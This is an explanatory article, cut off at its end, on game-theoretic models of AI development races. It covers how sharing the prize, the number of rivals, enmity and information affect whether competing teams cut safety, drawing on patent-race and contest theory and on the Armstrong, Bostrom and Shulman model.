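# Winner-take-all and shared prizes in models of AI development races

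## Prizes, rivals and safety: the basic ideas

A race model of AI development is a simplified mathematical description of teams, usually companies or states, that compete to build a very capable AI system and can go faster by taking less care. Researchers use these models to work out when competition makes teams careless. The answer depends on how the teams divide the winnings, how many teams there are, how hostile they are to one another, and how hard alignment is, meaning how much time, effort or lost speed it takes to make the system do what its developers intend. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and the AI models add the possibility of an accident that ruins the winner as well as the losers.

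### What goes into a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of an AI race. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the probability that the AI causes a disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level.

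Later papers vary each of these parts. Subtracting safety from skill is one way to model a safety–speed trade-off, in which a team gives up some speed for each unit of safety it adds. The trade-off can exist even if safety work contributes to progress. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) assumes only that money spent on safety buys less speed than the same money spent elsewhere.

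"Highest score wins" is a simple case of a contest success function, a formula that turns the teams' efforts or speeds into each team's chance of winning or share of the prize. Most such formulas allow for luck, so a team slightly behind still wins fairly often.

A winner-take-all prize goes entirely to the first or best team. With a shared prize, the losing teams, or causes they value, also receive a part. A prize can be shared without generosity or a contract, since a country that loses the race may still gain a good deal from adopting the technology later. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams split the income from intermediate products in proportion to their speed, and two safe teams that finish together also split the final prize. A team's incentives depend on the prize spread, which is the difference between what it gets if it wins and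 what it gets if a rival wins safely.

Finally, most of the models treat disaster as shared, so an accident caused by one team destroys every team's payoff. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues do this by setting every firm's payoff to zero after a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, only the team that skipped precautions loses what it has earned. Models that run through time usually use a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of disaster over a year.

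### Two teams and a prize of 100

Two teams race for a prize of 100. The winner gets W and the loser gets 100 − W. Each team decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or to cut safety. If both choose the same, each wins half the time. A team that cuts safety against a careful rival wins 80% of the time. If the winner cut safety, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both teams with nothing. A careful winner never causes one. (The numbers are purely illustrative, and a risk other than 20% would move every threshold below.)

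In a winner-take-all race with W = 100, each team expects 50 if both are careful, since each wins half the time. If both cut safety, each still wins half the time, but the winner's system works only 80% of the time, so each expects 40. If only one cuts safety, it wins 80% of the time and its system works in 80% of those wins, so it expects 64. Its careful rival wins the other 20% of races, always safely, and expects 20.

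| W = 100 | Rival is careful | Rival cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is careful** | 50 for each | 20 for the team, 64 for the rival |
| **Team cuts safety** | 64 for the team, 20 for the rival | 40 for each |

If its rival is careful, a team gets 64 by cutting safety and 50 by being careful too. If the rival cuts safety, the team gets 40 by doing the same and 20 by being careful. Each team therefore does better by cutting safety whatever it expects the other to do, so both end up with 40 when they could have had 50. Each still wins half the time, but with a more dangerous system.

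This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each team gains by cutting safety whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cuts it than if both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs. A lone defector, here a team that cuts safety while the other does not, must get the most (64), followed by each of two cooperators (50), each of two defectors (40) and a lone cooperator (20). The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own, is for both teams to cut safety.

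Now let the loser have something. If both teams are careful, each still expects 50 for every value of W, because two evenly matched teams each expect half of the total however the winner and loser divide it. If both cut, each still expects 40, for the same reason. Only the lopsided cases change:

- the lone cutter expects 0.64 × W + 0.2 × (100 − W), which is 20 + 0.44W;
- its careful rival expects 0.2 × W + 0.64 × (100 − W), which is 64 − 0.44W.

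Cutting safety is the better choice against a careful rival when 20 + 0.44W exceeds 50, that is, when W is above about 68. Against a rival that also cuts safety, it is the better choice when 40 exceeds 64 − 0.44W, that is, when W is above about 55.

| Winner's part | Loser's part | Lone cutter expects | Careful rival expects | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 64 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
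| 80 | 20 | 55.2 | 28.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 | 40 | 46.4 | 37.6 | Coordination game |
| 50 | 50 | 42 | 42 | Care is best whatever the rival does |

The middle band, from about 55 to 68, is a coordination game, in which each team does best by matching its rival's choice to be careful or cut safety. Many authors call this version a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together. It has two Nash equilibria, both careful and both cutting, and which one the teams reach depends on what they expect of each other. At W = 60, a team does better on average by being careful if it thinks the chance of a careful rival is above 40%. At W = 65, it needs to be about 77% sure. A more even split therefore helps somewhat even inside this band, because a team needs less trust in its rival to choose care.

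Below about 55, trust no longer matters. A careful team that faces a careless one will probably lose, but it gives up little by losing, and when it wins, its care has removed the risk of disaster.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make cooperation more attractive: trust in the other side, a high value for mutual cooperation, a low value for mutual defection, a small loss from being the only cooperator, and a small gain from being the only defector. In this example, dividing the prize changes the last two but doesn't affect the payoffs when both sides take care or both cut corners on safety.

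Sharing the prize also gives the loser something to lose in a disaster, and the cutter has no selfish reason to count that loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the contest for the prize from the hazard externality, the part of the added danger that falls on others and that a lab therefore ignores. At W = 100, the lone cutter bears the two teams' whole expected loss from disaster, 16 points, because its rival would have got nothing from that victory anyway. At W = 60, the cutter bears 9.6 points and the rival 6.4. Sharing still discourages cutting here, because the cutter's gain from better odds shrinks much faster than its expected loss, from 30 points to 6. These losses exclude harm to the public, which is not a player in the game but would also suffer from the disaster.

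### Which game is the AI race?

The closest published model to this example is in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, meaning that the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the difference between the prizes, outweighs the shared loss. When that product is less than c, the game is a coordination game.

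Abraham and colleagues' model has no third region in which care is best whatever the rival does, because it applies the cost c as soon as one country accelerates, whoever wins the race. A country facing an accelerating rival will bear c anyway, so accelerating too adds no further cost. In the two-team example, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, so a careful team can prevent one by winning. Whether a generous enough split of the prize can make a team careful against a reckless rival depends on which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

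The thresholds also change when risk is personal, meaning that a disaster wipes out only the careless winner and the loser keeps its share of the prize. The upper threshold stays at about 68, because the payoffs for a team that cuts corners alone are the same. The lower one rises from about 55 to 60, because a careful loser now keeps its share even if its rival causes a disaster, which makes care somewhat easier to choose.

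Outside the journals, people argue about the label as if it settled the matter. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who had written that "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In the post, each side chooses whether to build superhuman AI. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to turn that game into a stag hunt. This threshold doesn't depend on what the loser gets, because "care" in the post means not building, and if both sides pause, neither loses. The loser's part does matter in the example above, where two careful teams still race and one of them will lose, so the threshold doesn't rule out making such races safer by dividing the prize.

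Company leaders sometimes talk as though they were in a coordination game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an interview at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, if he would support pausing as long as all his rivals were certain to do the same. "I think so," he said. Taken at face value, his answer fits a coordination game better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by racing while the others pause. But the answer is weak evidence about payoffs, because it did not commit him to pausing.

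People also don't reliably play the equilibrium, even when they know the payoffs exactly. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, the RAND mathematicians usually credited with discovering the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this showed little about a single round, because repetition changes the game. Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions and which of them a conclusion depends on. Experiments can show how people choose when the payoffs are fixed for them. Observation can show what real competitors did, but nobody can rerun a real race with a different prize.

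### Division, decisiveness and enmity

People often use "winner-take-all" to mean any of three things: that the winner gets everything, that a small lead decides who wins, or that losing to a particular rival would be intolerable. Each can be true without the others.

Suppose the prize stays at W = 100 and only the odds change, so that cutting safety against a careful rival gives a team a 55% chance of winning instead of 80%. The team that cuts now expects 44, less than the 50 it would get by being careful. Its careful rival expects 45, more than the 40 it would get by cutting too. Each team therefore does best by being careful, whatever its rival does, even though the winner still takes the whole prize.

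That 80% combines the safety–speed trade-off, defined above, with decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in effort or speed raises the chance of winning. A team might gain a lot of speed by cutting safety and still be unlikely to win if the last steps to the goal are mostly luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, treat decisiveness as a separate parameter. At its lowest value, performance hardly affects who wins. In the limit as it grows, the better performer is certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

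Enmity is how bad a team finds a rival's safe victory, from 0 (as good as its own victory) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). It can cancel the effect of either sharing the prize or giving it all to the winner. If the winner takes all 100 but each team is as pleased by the other's safe success as by its own, mutual care is worth 100 to each team and mutual cutting 80. If only one team cuts, both expect 84. Care is then the best choice whatever the other team does, even though the loser gets no money. If the money is instead split 50–50 between teams so hostile that the loser's 50 is no comfort, the payoffs are 25 each for mutual care, 20 each for mutual cutting, 32 for a lone cutter and 10 for its careful rival. These are half the original winner-take-all figures, so the teams again face a prisoner's dilemma.

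The prize spread has to include everything a team cares about, and a contract can change only some of that. A promise to pay the losers narrows the spread for two companies that want money, but it may barely narrow it for two governments that each fear the other's supremacy.

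## Patent races and contests without a disaster

Economists studied the prize spread long before anyone applied it to AI. In their models, rivals compete for a prize by spending money or effort that they can't recover, whether they win or lose. No accident can destroy the prize, so the models cover only part of the question about safety, which is how the prize's size and division affect how hard rivals compete for it.

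### The Tullock contest

The most widely used contest model is named after the economist Gordon Tullock, who gave it its usual form in 1980 while studying how people compete for political favours. Each player chooses how much to spend. A player's chance of winning is its own spending raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all players' spending, each raised to the same power. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. At r = 0, spending makes no difference. At r = 1, a player who accounts for 60% of the spending wins 60% of the time. At r = 2, the same player wins about 69% of the time against a single rival.

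Let V be the prize spread. Every player gets at least the loser's reward, so only V is at stake. If each rival spends x and one player spends y, that player's chance of winning is

yʳ / (yʳ + (n − 1)xʳ).

When y equals x, one more unit of spending raises this chance by r(n − 1)/(n²x). The extra unit costs 1 and brings in V times that increase. In a symmetric equilibrium the two must be equal, so each player spends

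x = r(n − 1)V/n².

In the survey *The theory of contests*, Corchón derives this result for r up to 1 and shows that there is no other equilibrium. The players are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings.

With r = 1 and V = 100, the formula gives:

| Players | Each spends | All spend together | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
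| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

When more players compete, each spends less, because an extra unit of spending raises a player's chance of winning by less. Total spending still rises, and ten players together spend nearly as much as the prize is worth.

The formula also holds for more decisive contests, as long as r is no higher than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two players and 1.25 for five. Above that limit, each player following the formula would spend more than its average winnings, V/n, and would do better to spend nothing. But if everybody spent nothing, any player could win the whole prize by spending a tiny amount. There is therefore no equilibrium in which all players spend the same fixed amount, so they randomise or some of them stay out.

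### Fixed shares and proportional shares

Suppose two players compete for the same 100, but the winner gets 60 and the loser gets 40. Each is guaranteed 40, so they compete only for the other 20. With r = 1, each spends 5, a fifth of what it spent when the winner took everything, and its expected payoff after spending rises from 25 to 45.

The same split reduces spending less when there are more players. If five players compete for 100 and the winner again gets 60, the four losers get 10 each. The spread is then 50 and each player spends 8, half the winner-take-all figure. The winner would have to give up more of the prize for spending to fall by the same proportion as it does with two players.

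Some ways of sharing the prize do not reduce spending. If the two players divide the 100 in proportion to what they spend, a player who accounts for 60% of the spending receives 60. In the winner-take-all contest with r = 1, that player had a 60% chance of receiving 100, which is also worth 60 on average. The two arrangements give the same average for every combination of spending, so a risk-neutral player has the same best choice in both, and each player again spends 25. Corchón notes that a contest success function can represent either a player's chance of winning or their share of the prize. Risk-averse players would prefer the certain share to the gamble, and they might not spend the same amount in both cases.

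Sharing the prize reduces effort only if a player's reward responds little to its relative effort. A fixed 60/40 split works because most of the money doesn't depend on effort. Shares that respond weakly to effort can have the same effect. If the two players divide the 100 in proportion to the fifth root of their spending (r = 0.2), a player who spends twice as much as its rival receives about 53, instead of the 67 it would receive if shares were directly proportional to spending. Each player then spends 5, just as under the 60/40 split.

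When several AI companies sell to the same customers and make money, the market is not winner-take-all, but they may still race as hard as they would for a single prize if each one's revenue closely follows its relative speed or quality. The teams in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* split their intermediate income this way.

### Patent races

A Tullock contest has no clock. In a patent race the prize goes to whoever invents first, and nobody knows when that will be.

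Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a race in which identical firms each make one payment at the start. The payment buys a discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the firm makes the invention if nobody has yet. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of the combined discovery rate, multiplied by the chance that some firm has won by then. The share is a contest success function like Tullock's. As in the Tullock contest, each firm invests less when another rival joins.

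Lee and Wilde (1980) changed how firms pay in their reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*. Each firm pays a fixed sum to enter and then a running cost that stops when one wins. With this change, adding a rival makes each firm spend at a higher rate, the opposite of Loury's result.

A firm that wins today collects the prize but gives up the chance to win it later. Rivals make that chance less valuable, since one of them will probably win soon, so winning now is worth more to the firm and it spends faster. Loury's firms don't face this tradeoff because they pay in advance, and a new rival only lowers the odds that the payment was worthwhile.

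To illustrate the difference, suppose the prize is 100, a firm's yearly discovery rate is one tenth of the square root of its spending, and there is no entry fee or cost of waiting.

| Model | Firms | Each firm spends | Each firm's average total | Average wait for the invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loury | 2 | 12.5 once | 12.5 | 1.4 years |
| Loury | 5 | 8 once | 8 | 0.7 years |
| Lee and Wilde | 2 | 11.1 a year | 16.7 | 1.5 years |
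| Lee and Wilde | 5 | 19.8 a year | 8.9 | 0.45 years |

Under Lee and Wilde's assumptions, each firm in a five-firm race spends almost twice as fast as each firm in a two-firm race, but the race is so much shorter that each spends less in total. In this example, the two models differ on how more rivals affect the pace of spending, but in both, more rivals mean that each firm spends less in total and the invention comes earlier. For a race in which haste is the danger, the pace of spending seems more important than the total. Which model fits better depends on when a company commits its money. A company that has already paid for a data centre is closer to Loury's firm, and one that decides each month how many chips to rent is closer to Lee and Wilde's.

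A payment to the loser slows this kind of race as well. If the losing firm in a two-firm Lee and Wilde race receives 40 of the 100, each firm's spending falls from about 11 a year to 0.4, and the average wait rises from 1.5 years to 7.5. The example overstates the delay, because firms that dislike waiting would want to end the race sooner. But the payment would still lengthen the wait, which is a drawback for anyone who wants the invention quickly.

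### Should the first inventor take everything?

Patent law can give the first inventor the whole market, or it can let others who later make the same invention independently sell it too. Some writers in law and economics had argued that the second rule was better for society under mild conditions. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, object that it may turn the race into a waiting game and lead firms to waste money on inventing the same thing twice. In a model that includes both effects, they find winner-take-all preferable in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

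Their standard is the benefit to society from an invention that is assumed to be safe. Someone worried about a dangerous technology might see a waiting game, one of the two objections to sharing, as an advantage. The other objection would still apply. If a latecomer has to build the technology itself to earn its share, the loser keeps building after the winner has finished. A payment without that condition avoids this.

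Sharing the prize can also keep people working on a project they would otherwise drop. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies a prize for an innovation that may be impossible. The organiser needs only one success, and decides both how to divide the prize and whether to announce successes as they happen. The researchers are identical and risk-neutral, and they grow more pessimistic with every failure they see.

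Halac and colleagues explain the idea with two researchers and two periods, and some numbers show how it works. Let the innovation be possible with a chance of 50%. If it is possible, a researcher who works for one period succeeds half the time. A period of work costs 10 and the prize is 100. Both researchers find it worthwhile to work in the first period. Whether a researcher who has failed will carry on depends on the rules:

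| Rule | Average reward from working in the second period, after failing in the first | Does the researcher carry on? |
|---|---|---|
| First success takes all, successes announced | 7.5, if the rival failed too | No |
| Successful researchers share equally, successes announced | 7.5, if the rival failed too | No |
| First success takes all, successes hidden | 6.25 | No |
| Successful researchers share equally, successes hidden | 10.4 | Yes |

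When the organiser announces successes, two failures lower the chance that the innovation is possible from 50% to 20%, and both researchers give up. When the organiser hides successes, a researcher who has failed knows only about its own failure. Its rival may have succeeded, which would mean that the innovation is possible. This encourages the researcher to continue under equal sharing, because half the prize would still be available, but not under winner-take-all, because the prize would already be gone.

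In their full model, winner-take-all with open announcements is best when half the prize would not be worth the effort even to a researcher who knew that the innovation was possible. Equal sharing with hidden results is best when the prize split equally among all the researchers would still be worth the effort to such a researcher. Both results assume that an earlier success never earns less than a later one. Deck and Kimbrough (2017) ran contests of this kind in the laboratory in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*.

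A shared prize does not always reduce effort. AI companies that keep their results secret and expect to share the market might persist with an approach they would have abandoned if they had known that everyone else had failed at it. This can happen only when it is uncertain whether the approach will work. If everyone knows that it will, hiding results does not help the contest organiser, and a winner-take-all contest with public results produces the most effort.

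### Dividing a purse by rank

The question of how to divide prize money goes back to 1902, when the statistician Francis Galton asked how the organiser of a competition should split £100 between first and second place. He proposed a ratio of three to one, but he didn't say what the organiser was trying to achieve. Most later work assumes that the organiser wants as much effort as possible, so a reader interested in calming a race has to look in the results for the splits that reduce effort.

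Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, study Galton's problem with at least three risk-neutral contestants. Each knows its own ability but not its rivals'. Luck plays no part, so whoever makes the most effort comes first. Moldovanu and Sela point out that with two contestants, only the difference between the prizes matters, as in the 60/40 example above.

With three or more contestants, a second prize makes the weak and middling ones try harder, because second place is within their reach. The strongest ease off, because they lose less by narrowly missing first place. If each unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less, the loss of effort from the strongest always outweighs the gain from the others, so a single prize produces the most effort. If each unit costs more than the last (convex costs), several prizes may produce more. For three contestants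 whose costs rise with the square of their effort, and whose abilities are spread evenly over a certain range, effort is highest when about 63% of the prize money goes to first place and 37% to second.

Moldovanu and Sela illustrate convex costs with a $20 prize that the economist Avinash Dixit offers to the student who claps longest at the end of his game theory course. The pain of clapping grows quickly with time, so Moldovanu and Sela recommend several prizes.

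They also consider an organiser who wants to minimise effort. If each unit of effort costs the same and there can be at most two prizes, that organiser should make the two prizes equal. In their example with three contestants, moving from one prize to two equal ones lowers average effort by about 15%. This is much smaller than the 80% fall in the two-player example, probably because one contestant still comes last and gets nothing.

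*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) shows that when identical contestants have convex costs, more unequal prizes always lower effort, and so does adding contestants. This appears to be the opposite of the results so far. Luck again plays no part, but here every contestant knows that its rivals are equally able.

*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) reproduces the short proof. When evenly matched contestants compete this fiercely, their effort costs them, on average, as much as they win. With n contestants, each one's average cost is therefore 1/n of the total prize money, however the organiser divides it among the places above last. More unequal prizes make contestants vary their effort more, sometimes trying extremely hard and sometimes hardly at all. Under convex costs, uneven effort costs more than steady effort with the same average. Since the average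 cost can't change, average effort must fall. If each further unit of effort instead costs less than the last, the same reasoning shows that more unequal prizes raise average effort.

The proof relies on last place getting nothing. A worked case with three contestants, a purse of 100 and a cost equal to the square of effort shows how much depends on that:

| Prizes for first, second and third | Average effort of each contestant |
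|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 5.0 |
| 50, 50, 0 | 5.6 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 3.5 |
| 33⅓ each | 0 |

Moving prize money from first place to second raises effort by about 11%. If the last contestant also gets a share, there is less to compete for and effort drops. Kim and colleagues leave such schemes out of their comparison because paying the worst performer always weakens incentives, but weaker incentives are what an organiser wants when trying to calm a race. Fang and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that winner-take-all prizes make a race gentle, though it is a good reason not to assume that every transfer from the winner to a runner-up will slow the race.

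Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, find that a single prize produces the most effort when extreme strokes of luck are very rare. When they are more common, as in the sales of creative and innovative products, sharing the prize produces more effort. Nobody has a settled estimate of how common such luck is in AI research.

### When speed costs safety

None of the models above lets players choose how safe to be. The closest is Kim and colleagues' own model, in which each player chooses how much effort to make and how risky an approach to take. Their example is the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a competition to find the best locomotive for the Liverpool and Manchester railway. One entry, the Cycloped, was powered by a horse and fairly predictable. Another, the Novelty, could have produced unprecedented power or failed spectacularly. The winner was the Rocket, a steam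 engine that combined several recent innovations.

Players in this model can add any gamble to their results that leaves the average unchanged, and Fang and colleagues' discouraging effect then disappears. Under convex costs, players make the same effort however the organiser divides the prize among the places above last, and more unequal prizes only make the results more variable. Across a wide range of other cost functions, winner-take-all produces the most effort. The convex-cost result is the interesting one for safety because dividing the prize more evenly reduces gambling without reducing effort. An organiser who dislikes variable results therefore has a reason to share the prize even if sharing doesn't slow the contestants.

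When a locomotive failed at the Rainhill trials, its rivals became more likely to win, but a shared disaster in an AI race would ruin the rivals too. Models of patent races and contests without such a disaster therefore can't be used to estimate how much extra risk a team takes because it ignores its rivals' share of the loss.

A company that expects to gain less from winning may cut its whole budget, including testing, so less effort doesn't necessarily mean more care. The danger depends on how the company balances speed against safety, and a model with a single effort variable doesn't represent that balance.

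Prize size also affects the two kinds of model differently. In a Tullock contest, a prize ten times as large makes each player spend ten times as much. In the two-team example with a 20% chance of disaster, multiplying the prize by ten multiplies every payoff by ten, so neither team has any reason to change its choice. Cutting safety there risks losing the prize itself, so the expected loss grows with the prize. A larger prize makes a team more reckless only if some cost or loss stays fixed, such as the salaries of the safety staff or the damage a disaster would do to things other than the prize. Abraham and colleagues' model has a fixed loss of this kind, so a larger prize makes racing more tempting there.

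## The first AI race model: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

In October 2013, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman introduced a very short model with a choice of safety level and a shared disaster, both of which patent-race models lack. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published it as a technical report, and a journal version followed in 2016. Many later models of AI races extend this one or change one of its assumptions.

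### The rules of the race

The team with the highest score (capability minus safety) wins, and its safety level s is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. The full model has n teams, and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.

Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The enmity e is the same for every team.

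Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.3. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.3, so the less capable team wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If e = 0.5, the winner's expected payoff is 0.3 and the loser's is 0.15. The loser would have done better by lowering its safety level to 0.59, since it would then have won with an expected payoff of 0.59.

All the teams know n, µ and e. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three cases: each team knows no team's capability, only its own, or every team's.

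### When no team knows any capability

Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that developers don't know their own capability. They note that AI developers in 2013 knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI would be or which route would lead to it.

If no team knows anything that sets it apart, they all face the same decision, so in the natural equilibrium they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects.

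The cut makes the team win slightly more often, because it can now win with a capability up to ε lower, whatever its best rival's capability. The chance that the team's capability falls in that band is ε/µ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success, worth (1 − e)s to the team, with its own, worth s. The team gains es from each extra win, so its expected gain is εes/µ.

The team also runs more risk in the races it would have won anyway. It would have won with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

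In equilibrium the gain and the loss must be equal, which gives

s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. With µ = 1, the risks are:

| Teams | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. When five teams race at e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.04. If all five took full precautions, each would still win a fifth of the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.2.

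Armstrong and colleagues describe how real teams might reach such an equilibrium through a ratchet, in which each team trims its safety a little in response to the others. For example, with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, a team facing a rival with full safety does best at a safety level of about 0.82, which raises its chance of winning from a half to two thirds. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to that is 0.62, then 0.57, and so on down to 0.50. The ratchet stops there because, with any further cut, a team would lose more from victories that end in disaster than it would gain from winning more often.

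Bostrom included a version of the model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and wrote that a race could drive precautions down to a minimum. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, points out that teams would usually stop short of that, since a team that spends nothing on safety is competing for a world that will be worth nothing. This is consistent with the formula, in which safety gets close to zero only if µ is tiny compared with en.

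### When teams know their own capability

A team that knows its own capability can choose its level of safety accordingly. A strong team will probably win without skimping on safety, so extra risk would jeopardize that win. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

Call the team's capability x. In equilibrium the most capable team always wins, so this team's chance of winning is the chance that all its rivals are below x, which is (x/µ) to the power n − 1. Suppose safety rises in proportion to capability, so that s = kx. Each additional unit of capability then adds only 1 − k to a team's score, because the team spends the rest on safety. A cut of ε therefore takes the team past rivals whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. Setting the gain from those extra wins equal to the added risk in the others leaves

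e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e(n − 1)).

A team with capability x below K = 1 + e(n − 1) chooses safety x/K, and a team above K takes full precautions. With two teams and e = 1, K is 2, so a team with capability 0.5 chooses safety 0.25 and a team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75.

### When every capability is public

If the teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap between the best and the second best matters. Call it Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. A win at that level is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

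s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that satisfies this, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. If e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. With the same lead, the leader chooses 0.6 if e = 0.5.

The second team loses either way, so it could be more careless than this reasoning requires and force the leader to lower its safety further. Emery-Xu and colleagues resolve this by adding some luck, which gives the second team a reason to choose its safety sensibly, and then letting the luck shrink to zero. They get the same result for the leader and find that the second team chooses 1 − e times the leader's safety.

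To get the overall risk of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have:

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

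### Does information make the race more dangerous?

The result that made the report well known is that teams are safest when they know nothing. These are the risks for two teams:

| µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the second row, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's have an even chance of winning. At µ = 2, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning too little to be worth the risk, so both are fully careful. A team that learns its own capability is low has a less than even chance of winning, so it has less to lose and cuts safety. If both teams know both capabilities and the two are close, the trailing team could make sure of winning with a small cut, so the leader has to give up most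 of its safety to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information. Ignorance is safest for every value of n, µ and e in the model, except where two cases tie at zero risk. Private information is safer than public information when capability varies widely and enmity is high, and less safe when capability varies little and enmity is low. At e = 1 and µ up to 1, the two are equally safe.

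When µ is large, the risk is much lower with private information than with public information. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% with private information and 9.7% with public information. Under private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are even weaker. Under public information, two strong teams can also endanger everyone if they are close in capability.

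This result doesn't mean that AI developers should keep secrets, because secrecy can also make it harder to build trust. EA Forum's *AI race*, an encyclopaedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, adds this second hazard to the one in the model, noting that teams may adopt a culture of secrecy if they come to believe that ignorance is safer. Armstrong and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote. In the table, at µ = 2 and e = 1, moving from public to private information lowers the risk from 42% to 33%. If openness instead built enough trust to halve enmity, the risk would be 23% with everything public.

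The ranking also depends on the rule that the highest score always wins, and later models that allow for luck change part of it.

### More teams usually mean more risk

With no information, cutting safety by ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many teams there are. But the added risk of disaster matters only if that team wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. At a safety level of 0.5, with µ = 1 and e = 1, a cut of 0.01 raises a team's expected payoff by 0.005 through the extra chance of winning. The added risk lowers it by 0.005 with two teams but only 0.002 with five, so five teams keep cutting until safety falls to 0.2.

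With public information, adding teams raises the risk because it narrows the average gap between the best and second-best team. That gap is µ/(n + 1), which is a third of the capability range for two teams and a sixth for five. At µ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

Private information is the exception. With e = 0.5, the risks are:

| µ | Two teams | Five teams |
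|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 72% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |

With more rivals, a team of a given capability is less careful, but the winner is less likely to be weak. In a two-team race with µ = 5, a team takes risks if its capability is below 1.5, and there is a 9% chance that both teams are below that threshold. With five teams the threshold rises to 3, but the chance that all five are below it is only about 8%. When they are, the best team tends to be closer to the threshold than in a two-team race, so the winner's average risk is one sixth instead of one third. The risk curves for two and five teams cross at a µ of about 3.8.

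Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up to exploit this, because the new teams would have to forget how capable the others were, and the benefit appears only where the risk is already low. Their main advice on the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge.

### What µ measures

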